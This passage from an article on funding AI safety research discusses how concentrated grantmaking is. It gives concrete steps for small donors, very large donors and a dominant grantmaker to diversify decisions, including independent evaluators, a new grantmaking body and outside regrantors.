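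Public money doesn't always bring an independent decision about what to fund, either. Bak-Coleman criticises the US National Science Foundation for putting $17.25m into a programme at the Laude Institute, which a venture capitalist launched. A committee there gives eight teams $250,000 each, and six months later the teams compete for $10m. Bak-Coleman thinks the topics favour research that industry wants. Governments that want to counterbalance private funders should have their own reviewers choose at least some of the projects. Universities can help by paying the salaries of researchers whose grants run out.

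### Where three kinds of funder could start

A donor with $1m can fund projects that larger funders have missed, though this won't do much to reduce the field's overall concentration. For funders who don't already trust an evaluator, Habryka suggests spending about ten hours reading the evaluators' notes on Lightcone Commons, which is a good first step. The aim is to find an evaluator who disagrees with the large funders and explains why convincingly. The fees would be about $50,000. By Green-Lowe's estimate, the same sum would hire an analyst for three months to write criteria and run a grant round, which might suit a donor who cares about one neglected subject. The plan is failing if, a year later, most of the money has gone to groups that Coefficient was already funding, which is easy to check on Trace.

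A donor with $500m could spend $100m a year for five years, more than any AI safety philanthropy except Coefficient gave in 2025. Lewars thinks anyone giving more than $100m should seriously consider starting a new grantmaker with at least part of the money. The first step is to find a director who has run grants in another field, and to agree in writing which grants the donor won't veto. While the director hires staff, some of the money can go through existing smaller funds. It would be a bad sign if the new grantmaker kept rejecting the same applicants as Coefficient for the same reasons. To check for this, the director can ask applicants who else has turned them down, after deciding on their applications so that the answer doesn't influence the decision.

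A dominant grantmaker can let other people make some of its grant decisions without giving up its strategy. It could start by setting aside 1% of its budget for outside regrantors and promising to veto their grants only on legal grounds. For Coefficient that would be about $10m a year, nearly five times the latest budget of Manifund's regrantors. Somebody outside the organisation should choose at least half of the new regrantors, because its staff would tend to pick people whose judgement they already trust. The arrangement is failing if regrantors ask the staff which projects they would be comfortable with. An outside body could run an anonymous survey each year asking regrantors whether they had dropped a grant because they expected the staff to be uncomfortable with it.
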